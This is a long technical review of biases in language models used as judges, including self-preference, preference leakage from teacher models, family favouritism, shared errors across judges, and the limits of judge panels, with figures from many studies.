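Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the last token is instead an unusual word with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. Models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model.

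Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether this alone could produce self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a human verdict, and had eight of the models act as judges. Their metric compares how often a judge agrees with people when people prefer the judge's own answer and when they prefer the rival's:

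$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival} \mid \text{people prefer rival})$$

A value of 0 means no bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the pairs it judged, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852, or 94.5%. They preferred the rival's answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42%. The difference, 0.52, was the largest of the eight.

Some of that 0.52 probably reflects the quality of GPT-4's answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in seven out of eight of these comparisons, so many of its wins were likely clear and many of its losses narrow. Even a fair judge makes more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and this metric would count its mistakes on GPT-4's narrow losses as self-preference.

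To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Koala 13B and OASST-Pythia 12B, all small open models from 2023, favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Their preference was about as strong when they had written neither answer as when they had written one. Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which had written none of the answers they judged, also favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

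Whether this counts as self-preference depends on whether the term describes the effect or the cause. The judge does overrate its own answers, since they are usually the most familiar to it, but it would overrate another author's answer just as much if the perplexity were the same. If that is right, keeping a model from judging its own answers does not remove the bias, because other models that write similarly would still benefit.

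The evidence that familiarity causes self-preference is weaker than the evidence that judges like familiar text. OASST-Pythia had a slightly negative bias score, even though it overrated low-perplexity answers and its own answers had lower perplexity for it than other models' did. GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, was left out of the perplexity test because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. They also did not alter any text to make it more or less familiar, and low-perplexity answers may also be more fluent or more conventional.

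Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compare both explanations in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether answers met individual yes-or-no criteria. They report that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own output and with the length of that output, and less with perplexity. This suggests that familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, is not the whole explanation. But the evidence is again correlational, and the link with length means that a judge may be favouring a feature its answers happen to have.

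### Disguised answers

Panickssery and colleagues had suggested a more direct test, altering the text so that the judge no longer recognises it as its own. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, did this with QuALITY, a test of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a short reason. The researchers kept the pairs in which only one answer was correct and focused on those in which the judge's own answer was wrong. There, judges tended to prefer the answer they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

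The lightest disguise replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms chosen by another model. Judges then recognised their answers less often and picked the correct rival answer more often. Judges that had written neither answer reacted much less to the same edits, and 30 human annotators who compared 500 answers with their edited versions found no difference in quality. A drop in quality therefore does not fully explain the effect of the edits.

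The table shows the effect on four more judges, all from 2025. Its last two columns cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Recognises its own answer | The same, after the edits | Picks the correct rival | The same, after the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
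| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Both effects are in the direction the recognition hypothesis predicts, but their sizes don't match it well. Mistral Small improved the most as a judge, although it rarely recognised its own answers and the edits barely changed that. A test on programming tasks gave a similar result. Mahbub and Feng rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's failed solutions in a different coding style without changing what the code did. When these were compared with GPT-3.5's solutions, the judge's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own solutions stayed at about 14%. The test had few questions, but something other than recognition seems to have changed the verdicts.

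Familiarity could also explain the result of the synonym test. A synonym is often a less likely word than the one the model chose, so swapping it in raises the answer's perplexity, as in the example above. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on small edits changing perplexity most for the model that wrote the text. The judge that wrote an answer would therefore react to the edits more than other judges, even if it did not recognise the answer as its own. The test shows that self-preference depends partly on wording, but not whether recognition or familiarity is the reason.

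In the stronger disguise, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own words. Self-preference grew, and judges got better at telling which answer was originally theirs. If self-preference came from wording, whether through recognition or familiarity, it should have shrunk. Mahbub and Feng argue that when the difference in style is gone, judges go by what the answers claim and choose the one they agree with. They call this "shared belief".

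Shared belief could also explain the correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference. A judge that gave a wrong answer and still rates it correct will prefer that answer through ordinary error rather than favouritism. If it is asked which of two answers it wrote, the one it rates correct is a sensible guess. Recognition and preference would then rise and fall together without either causing the other. After controlling for such errors, Roytburg and colleagues found no excess self-preference on this reading test for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and only 6 to 8 points for Llama 4 Scout.

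The paraphrase result has its own problem, because a judge may weaken a correct argument it disagrees with when rewriting it. The human quality check that Mahbub and Feng report was for the synonym edits.

They then swapped the reasons to separate the effect of wording from that of belief. The correct option now came with a reason in the judge's own words, and the judge's wrong option came with a reason written by the rival. The three larger models chose the correct option more often after the swap, which Mahbub and Feng interpret as the models preferring their own writing. The two smaller models instead favoured the rival's reasons. The same split would appear if larger models wrote more convincing reasons, so this test is also inconclusive.

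### Labels

Changing a label without changing the text makes the label's effect easier to isolate. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with the name of its source, then swapped the names. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.73 when the names were correct and 0.32 when they were swapped, so its choices mostly followed the name. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap only lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.89, perhaps because GPT-4's preference for its own text was already so strong there. On XSUM, the swap affected GPT-3.5 less than GPT-4 and did not affect Llama 2. Because the names were those of real models, GPT-4's reputation, rather than being named as the author, may have affected its choices.

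*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with both model names and differences in style removed. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, saw a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. No model wrote a story, so the judges had no prose to recognise. The models still had characteristic tastes, which let a simple classifier identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

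In a first round without labels, several judges scored their own sets higher. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86, while Grok 4.3 and one of the Qwen models scored their own sets lower. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each quality to two neighbouring scores. Self-preference still varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points in a version of the analysis that kept all ten and let the effect differ between them.

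The experiment shows that a characteristic pattern of choices, which a classifier can detect, is not enough to make judges favour themselves on average. Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since a judge's own picks should be the most familiar to it. But all the sentences came from the same list, so the wording was equally familiar whoever had picked them. A judge that responds to familiar wording, or one that recognises its own prose, would therefore show no self-preference here.

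For the second round, the researchers formed 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own sets with another model's set that it had scored almost equally in the first round. Each model had made only 30 sets, so some appeared in more than one pair. The judge then scored every set under two labels, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Across the ten judges, the "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The set's true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, although the matching guaranteed that this difference would be small. The label had about the same effect on a judge's own sets as on other models' sets.

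All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as another model's, but their scores shifted in different ways. Compared with the unlabelled round, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

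The effect also appeared on ordinary text, in a follow-up with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Simple self-preference would not explain the lower feasibility score. The label may instead call up expectations about what a proposal from the judge or from another model is like.

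In the medical study, self-preference fell slightly when Ansari and colleagues put the correct model name on every answer. It would have risen if labels had worked as they did for the story ingredients. One possible reason is that a judge may not recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. The judges were also comparing eight full answers of very different quality, so a label was less likely to affect their judgement than when they compared two near-equal lists.

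Hiding names is still an easy precaution, but it did not remove the bias in the medical study, although the prompt included an instruction not to guess which model had written an answer. Labels are harder to avoid in self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own draft, because it is often clear from the prompt whose draft it is.

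## Bias toward related models and errors that judges share

Keeping a judge away from its own answers prevents self-preference in the strict sense, but the judge may still favour answers from related models, and several unrelated judges may make the same mistakes. These problems need different checks. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers from models X and Y and prefer each model's answer in 50. A judge related to X gives X 60 wins, while a judge related to Y gives X only 40. Running both judges reveals the gap, and averaging their verdicts cancels the favouritism. Now suppose that neither judge is related to either model, but X writes longer answers and both judges overrate length. Each gives X 60 wins. Because the judges agree, only human labels or another outside reference can reveal the error.

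### Preference leakage

Preference leakage can arise from training data that a model wrote or ranked. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) mainly study data that a model wrote. A teacher model writes answers to a large set of prompts, and developers train a second model, the student, on these answers. The teacher or a related model then judges the student against competitors. By this time the student has picked up habits of style and format from the teacher, and the judge may reward them. Li and colleagues define leakage as the case where a related judge scores the student's answers higher than an equally capable unrelated judge would.

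A teacher and a judge can be related in three ways. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either as a fine-tuned version of it or by training on its output. Or they can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do, with a similar design and overlapping training data.

In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two student models on each teacher's answers, one from Mistral 7B and one from Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without chat training because that training might have included other models' output. The teachers then compared the students in pairs on 500 hard questions (Arena-Hard) and 805 everyday ones (AlpacaEval 2.0).

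Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and $\bar W_i$ for the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The leakage score for teachers 1 and 2 is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-\bar W_1}{\bar W_1}+\frac{W_{22}-\bar W_2}{\bar W_2}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above the two judges' average of 54.05% for that student. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. If the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is much stronger. If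 that student wins 80% of comparisons on average, the score is about 1.6 times as high.

The table gives the scores averaged over the two sets of questions. The pairs with Claude come from a follow-up experiment.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
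| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score uses no human labels, so it cannot show which of the two judges is biased. A fair judge paired with a biased one also produces a positive score. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Compared with their verdicts, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama 3.3 least. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may both have judged their students fairly, or both may have overrated the same student by a similar amount.

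### How far the bias travels

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the Mistral student of GPT-4o wrote the training data for a new Mistral student, which GPT-4o then judged. The researchers did the same with Gemini. The new students were not trained on any answers by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the bias was nearly as strong as before. The family tests replaced the original judges first with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The low score for the older versions may partly reflect weaker judging, because a judge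 that often guesses gives both students a win rate closer to 50%, which lowers the score regardless of how the judge is related to them.

Leakage was much weaker when the teachers only ranked answers. The researchers first trained the students on human-written data, then had each teacher choose between pairs of answers and trained the students on those choices with DPO. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the teachers had written the answers. The difference is plausible because a ranking conveys only which of two texts the teacher preferred, while a written answer carries the teacher's style throughout. The DPO result comes from one pair of teachers and one small student model, so it is weak evidence that ranking is safe. When the students received no training and only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt, the score was −2.7%.

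Mixing in other data reduced the leakage. The score rose as the teacher's share of the training data increased from 10% to 100%, with no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared. Leakage also appeared in Chinese, with a score of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same student model in English. Li and colleagues report that smaller students show more leakage, but the trend is uneven. Among the Qwen2.5 students, the 3B model scored highest (35.4%), ahead of the 0.5B (31.1%) and the 14B (27.9%).

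When asked which answers came from a model trained on their data, the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing, so their bias did not depend on recognising their students. A small classifier trained on the answers was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written an answer, so the students' styles did differ. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. These results support the idea that judges favour familiar styles rather than recognise their students, though some of the drop may come from having one model rewrite everything.

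Li and colleagues found that telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias toward related models. They tested this on human-labelled comparisons that included student models of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. The judge erred in favour of the related model more often than against it, by 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning against bias. A correction learned from similar labelled examples lowered the difference to 7.3 points, but it requires human labels.

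A judge can also inherit a bias from its training data. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes small judges trained on verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4. These judges overrated GPT-4's answers, and both the verdicts and the feedback contributed to this bias. The version trained on GPT-4's data was more accurate on standard tests than one trained on GPT-3.5's, but did notably worse on a test designed to expose bias. Reward models can inherit preferences in a similar way.

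### Family ties

Judges can also favour models from their own family when neither model is the other's teacher. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares the support a model's answers receive from judges inside and outside its family. Every family tested received significantly more support from its own judge. Judges also assigned answers from their own family an average log-probability per token that was 0.69 higher, which corresponds to about half the perplexity. Adjusting for this measure of familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant.

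Other studies find weaker or less consistent effects. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did. A Llama judge gave its related model a win rate 2.6 points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave its related model one 2.8 points lower.

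*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used two newer judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work, and found no consistent advantage for a judge's own model family. On task accuracy, each judge scored its own family 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the other judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-5.4 rated the quality of its own family's descriptions 0.10 lower than Gemini did.

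Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, looked for the same effects in models that process images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

The researchers adjusted the average scores in two steps to separate preference from quality. They first rescaled each judge's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make strict and lenient judges comparable. They then rescaled the scores each caption writer received the same way. A final value of 1 means that a judge rated a model's captions one standard deviation above the average of all twelve judges.

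All twelve judges had a positive value for their own captions, with and without the references. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL was almost alone in rating its own captions so highly. The value doesn't show how large the gap was in points, because even a small gap would produce a high value if the other eleven judges agreed closely. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption about a beekeeper and beehives, although the image showed only wood.

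The family effects were less clear. The four Qwen-based models rated one another above average in 9 of 12 cases, compared with about 6 expected by chance. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models (1.40 and 1.30). Those models reuse parts of its training or build on a model that does, so the preference may come from that shared training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from unrelated companies, also favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues could not tell whether common training data or similar design was responsible. A weighted combination of five of the judges kept every preference value within 0.90 of zero.

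### Human labels in seven languages

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compare judges with people and with one another. They started with 125 English instructions, including 25 requests to summarise news articles, and translated 20 of the others by hand into six languages. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of answers per instruction. Annotators rejected 245 pairs, leaving 2,205. For each pair, a person picked the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve judges, from the small Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same pairs.

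Ties were very common, making up 94.6% of the human verdicts on safety, so Mikhailov and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives the three possible verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when humans did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro-F1, at 49.4 out of 100. Its accuracy was 68.8%, barely above the 66.0% a judge would get by always giving the most common human verdict.

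The table shows averages over the twelve judges. The position score would be +1 if judges always chose the answer shown first and −1 if they always chose the second. The last column shows how many percentage points more often judges preferred the longer answer than people did.

| Language | Pairs | Macro-F1 | Position score | Extra preference for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 32.2 | +0.21 | +7.5 |
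| French | 103 | 35.6 | +0.09 | +3.1 |
| Hindi | 200 | 52.0 | +0.07 | −2.8 |
| Norwegian | 174 | 35.1 | +0.20 | +8.9 |
| Spanish | 86 | 37.4 | +0.20 | +8.9 |
| Urdu | 200 | 44.3 | +0.11 | +8.1 |
| Yoruba | 200 | 31.4 | +0.08 | −0.7 |

Language alone cannot explain these differences. English has a low score even though the judges presumably know it best, and removing the additional English instructions hardly changes the score. The English answers came mostly from older models, and different people labelled the different languages. Annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs a tie on naturalness but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs, which probably reflects differences between the annotators more than between the languages. Yoruba has a more basic problem, because judges gave a readable verdict only 73.3% of the time, and Phi-4-mini only 1.9% of the time.

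Ten of the twelve judges preferred longer answers more often than people did. On average they chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the answers were of similar length, but judges chose the longer answer 9.1 points more often than people when it was at least twice as long. The gap between judges and people was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4). In Hindi and Yoruba the gap was negative, but it was close to zero without three small judges that often failed to give valid verdicts.

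### Relatives, or a taste for length?

PRIMEAPE includes twelve combinations of a judge and a related generator. For each, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often the judge preferred that generator's answers than people did. They then subtracted the same difference for six control judges from other families. Suppose people prefer a generator's answer in 50% of pairs, the related judge in 62% and the controls in 55%. The related judge's excess is 12 points and the controls' is 5, so the related judge's self-preference is 7 points.

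The human figure cancels out of this calculation if the people and the models all judged the same pairs, since 62 − 55 is also 7. The result then depends only on how the related judge differs from the controls. A judge that agrees perfectly with people could still get a positive result if the controls underrate the generator. Two of the controls, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were among the judges that often gave invalid verdicts.

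| Judge | Generator | Self-preference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4-0613 | +11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | 3.9 to 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | itself | +10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4-0613 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | 5.3 to 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | 5.0 to 7.7 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | itself | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
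| LLaMA-3.3-70B | LLaMA-3-70B | +5.3 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | LLaMA-3.3-70B | −1.3 | −4.1 to 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | LLaMA-3-70B | +6.2 | 4.5 to 8.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3.3-70B | +5.3 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3-70B | +5.2 | 2.6 to 7.8 |

Nine of the twelve combinations showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Averaged over all twelve, the effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). But judges did not always favour themselves or related models. GPT-4o-mini favoured itself but disfavoured GPT-4-0613, and LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

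Length may explain several of these results. GPT-4o-mini had the strongest extra preference for long answers of any judge. Its own answers appear only in the six other languages, and were the longest on average in each. GPT-4-0613 wrote the shortest English answers. GPT-5, the only judge that chose longer English answers less often than people did, favoured GPT-4-0613 the most. LLaMA-3-70B wrote the longest English answers, and all three Llama judges favoured both longer English answers and LLaMA-3-70B. The self-preference figures do not adjust for length.

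Claude is the clearest exception. Claude Sonnet 4 generally preferred longer answers, but it also favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers were among the shortest. A preference for length would have worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this result is better evidence of favouritism toward a related model than the rows for GPT-4o-mini.

### Errors common to unrelated judges

The five judges with the highest macro-F1 in PRIMEAPE come from five different companies: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and disagreed with the human label. If they had made errors independently at the 38% rate, all five would have been wrong less than 1% of the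 time. Some comparisons are harder than others, so errors would never be fully independent, but the difference is large. A majority vote of the five did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a second person reviewed the work without giving an independent verdict. PRIMEAPE therefore has no measure of agreement between annotators, which makes a kappa of 0.28 hard to interpret. In 57% of the unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, and another annotator might have picked a winner too. Even so, the judges share a general tendency to avoid declaring ties.

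The judges' explanations are little help in finding the errors, because they usually support the verdict even when it is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people a sample of explanations without the answers they referred to. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers could infer that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. Asking for explanations raised agreement with people by 1.4 points of macro-F1 when the judges assessed all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately.

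In PRIMEAPE, pairs of judges from the same model family agreed barely more than other pairs, with an average kappa of 0.30 compared with 0.29. One same-family pair, LLaMA-3.1-70B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, agreed much more (0.64). Most of the other same-family pairs combine a large model with a much smaller one, whose errors may be more random. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about related models of similar ability.

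A more direct measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this happened more often when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. Capable models from different companies may therefore share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found this among judges on RewardBench, where the average error correlation between leading judges from different companies was 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Leading and open-weight judges shared fewer errors with each other than judges within either group did.

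Even using a different kind of judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with cheaper decision models from two vendors. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and they tended to be wrong on the same cases. The researchers could not tell whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

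### A judge from another company

Using a judge from another company prevents a model from grading itself and usually reduces family favouritism. It can also help with other biases. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model check the answers of Qwen2.5-72B when the prompt contained misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, a checker from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the same-family checker on three of the four biases tested, though the best outside checker depended on the bias.

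Models from different companies can still be related through their training data. Vicuna is not an OpenAI model, but it was trained on GPT output, so it is related to a GPT judge. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. That difference is small and comes from only three models. Many developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often cannot check for such a link.

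A developer can keep the model that labels the training data separate from the one that evaluates the result. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that its models, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, probably learned from some of the same web text. Separation also doesn't remove preferences that judges share. If a new model writes answers twice as long as the old one's, a judge from another company may well overrate it too. To measure by how much, the developer would need people to label a sample of the answer pairs.

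## Panels of judges and scoring rubrics as remedies

A developer who compares models from many companies may not find a judge unrelated to all of them. One remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges, so that no single judge's bias decides the result. Another is to replace the overall verdict with narrow yes-or-no questions, whose answers depend less on the judge's taste.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

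Verga and colleagues argued for panels in 2024, using three cheap models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In five of their six datasets, models answered factual questions, each judge decided whether an answer contained the known correct one, and the panel took the majority verdict. For the sixth, a set of 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, each judge compared an answer with a fixed baseline on a five-point scale, and the panel averaged the scores.

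On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the panel's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. Much of this gap came from the prompt. GPT-4's kappa was 0.518 with instructions alone and 0.627 with worked examples. It reached 0.725 when the prompt also told it not to overthink the task or worry about real-world facts. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had been checking answers against its own knowledge instead of the reference answer.

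The prompt that raised GPT-4's kappa lowered GPT-3.5's from about 0.73 to 0.51 and the panel's to 0.699, below GPT-4's. If each uses its better prompt, the panel leads GPT-4 by 0.038 instead of 0.136.

The panel's lead over its own members is smaller still. The table gives kappa with human verdicts on the five question-answering sets.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | Command R | Haiku | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
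| Natural Questions | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | 0.827 | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | 0.846 | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.896 |

The panel narrowly beat its best member on two sets and narrowly lost to it on three. Its 0.014 lead on Natural Questions amounts to at most about five of the 688 labelled answers. But the panel came close to the best member on all five sets, and a developer without human labels would not know which member to pick, since the best was Haiku on three sets and Command R on two.

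The better argument for the panel is that its errors vary less from model to model. A judge that overrates every model by five points leaves their ranking unchanged, but errors that differ between models can distort it. On the two question sets that needed several searches, Verga and colleagues compared each model's accuracy as scored by each judge with its accuracy as scored by humans. The standard deviation of the difference was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. On Bamboogle, each of the panel's three members received its highest score from itself.

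On the Chatbot Arena prompts, the panel's ranking of nine models was also closer than GPT-4's to the human voters' ranking. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order as the voters' ranking minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.778 for the panel and 0.667 for GPT-4. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the panel agreed with the voters on 32 and GPT-4 on 30.

The panel's three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. The panel was cheaper because its models were small. A panel of leading models would cost more than any one of them.

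### Effective votes

The usual argument for panels assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. How much a panel loses when they don't follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides by $n^2$:

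$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

A panel of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges (9/4.52). With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to five. Adding judges with the same correlation $\rho$ cannot raise the equivalent number of independent judges above $1/\rho$, which is about 2.3 for a correlation of 0.44.

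*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula, from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The panel had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, with 100 human labels per item, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. A further test used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

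| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

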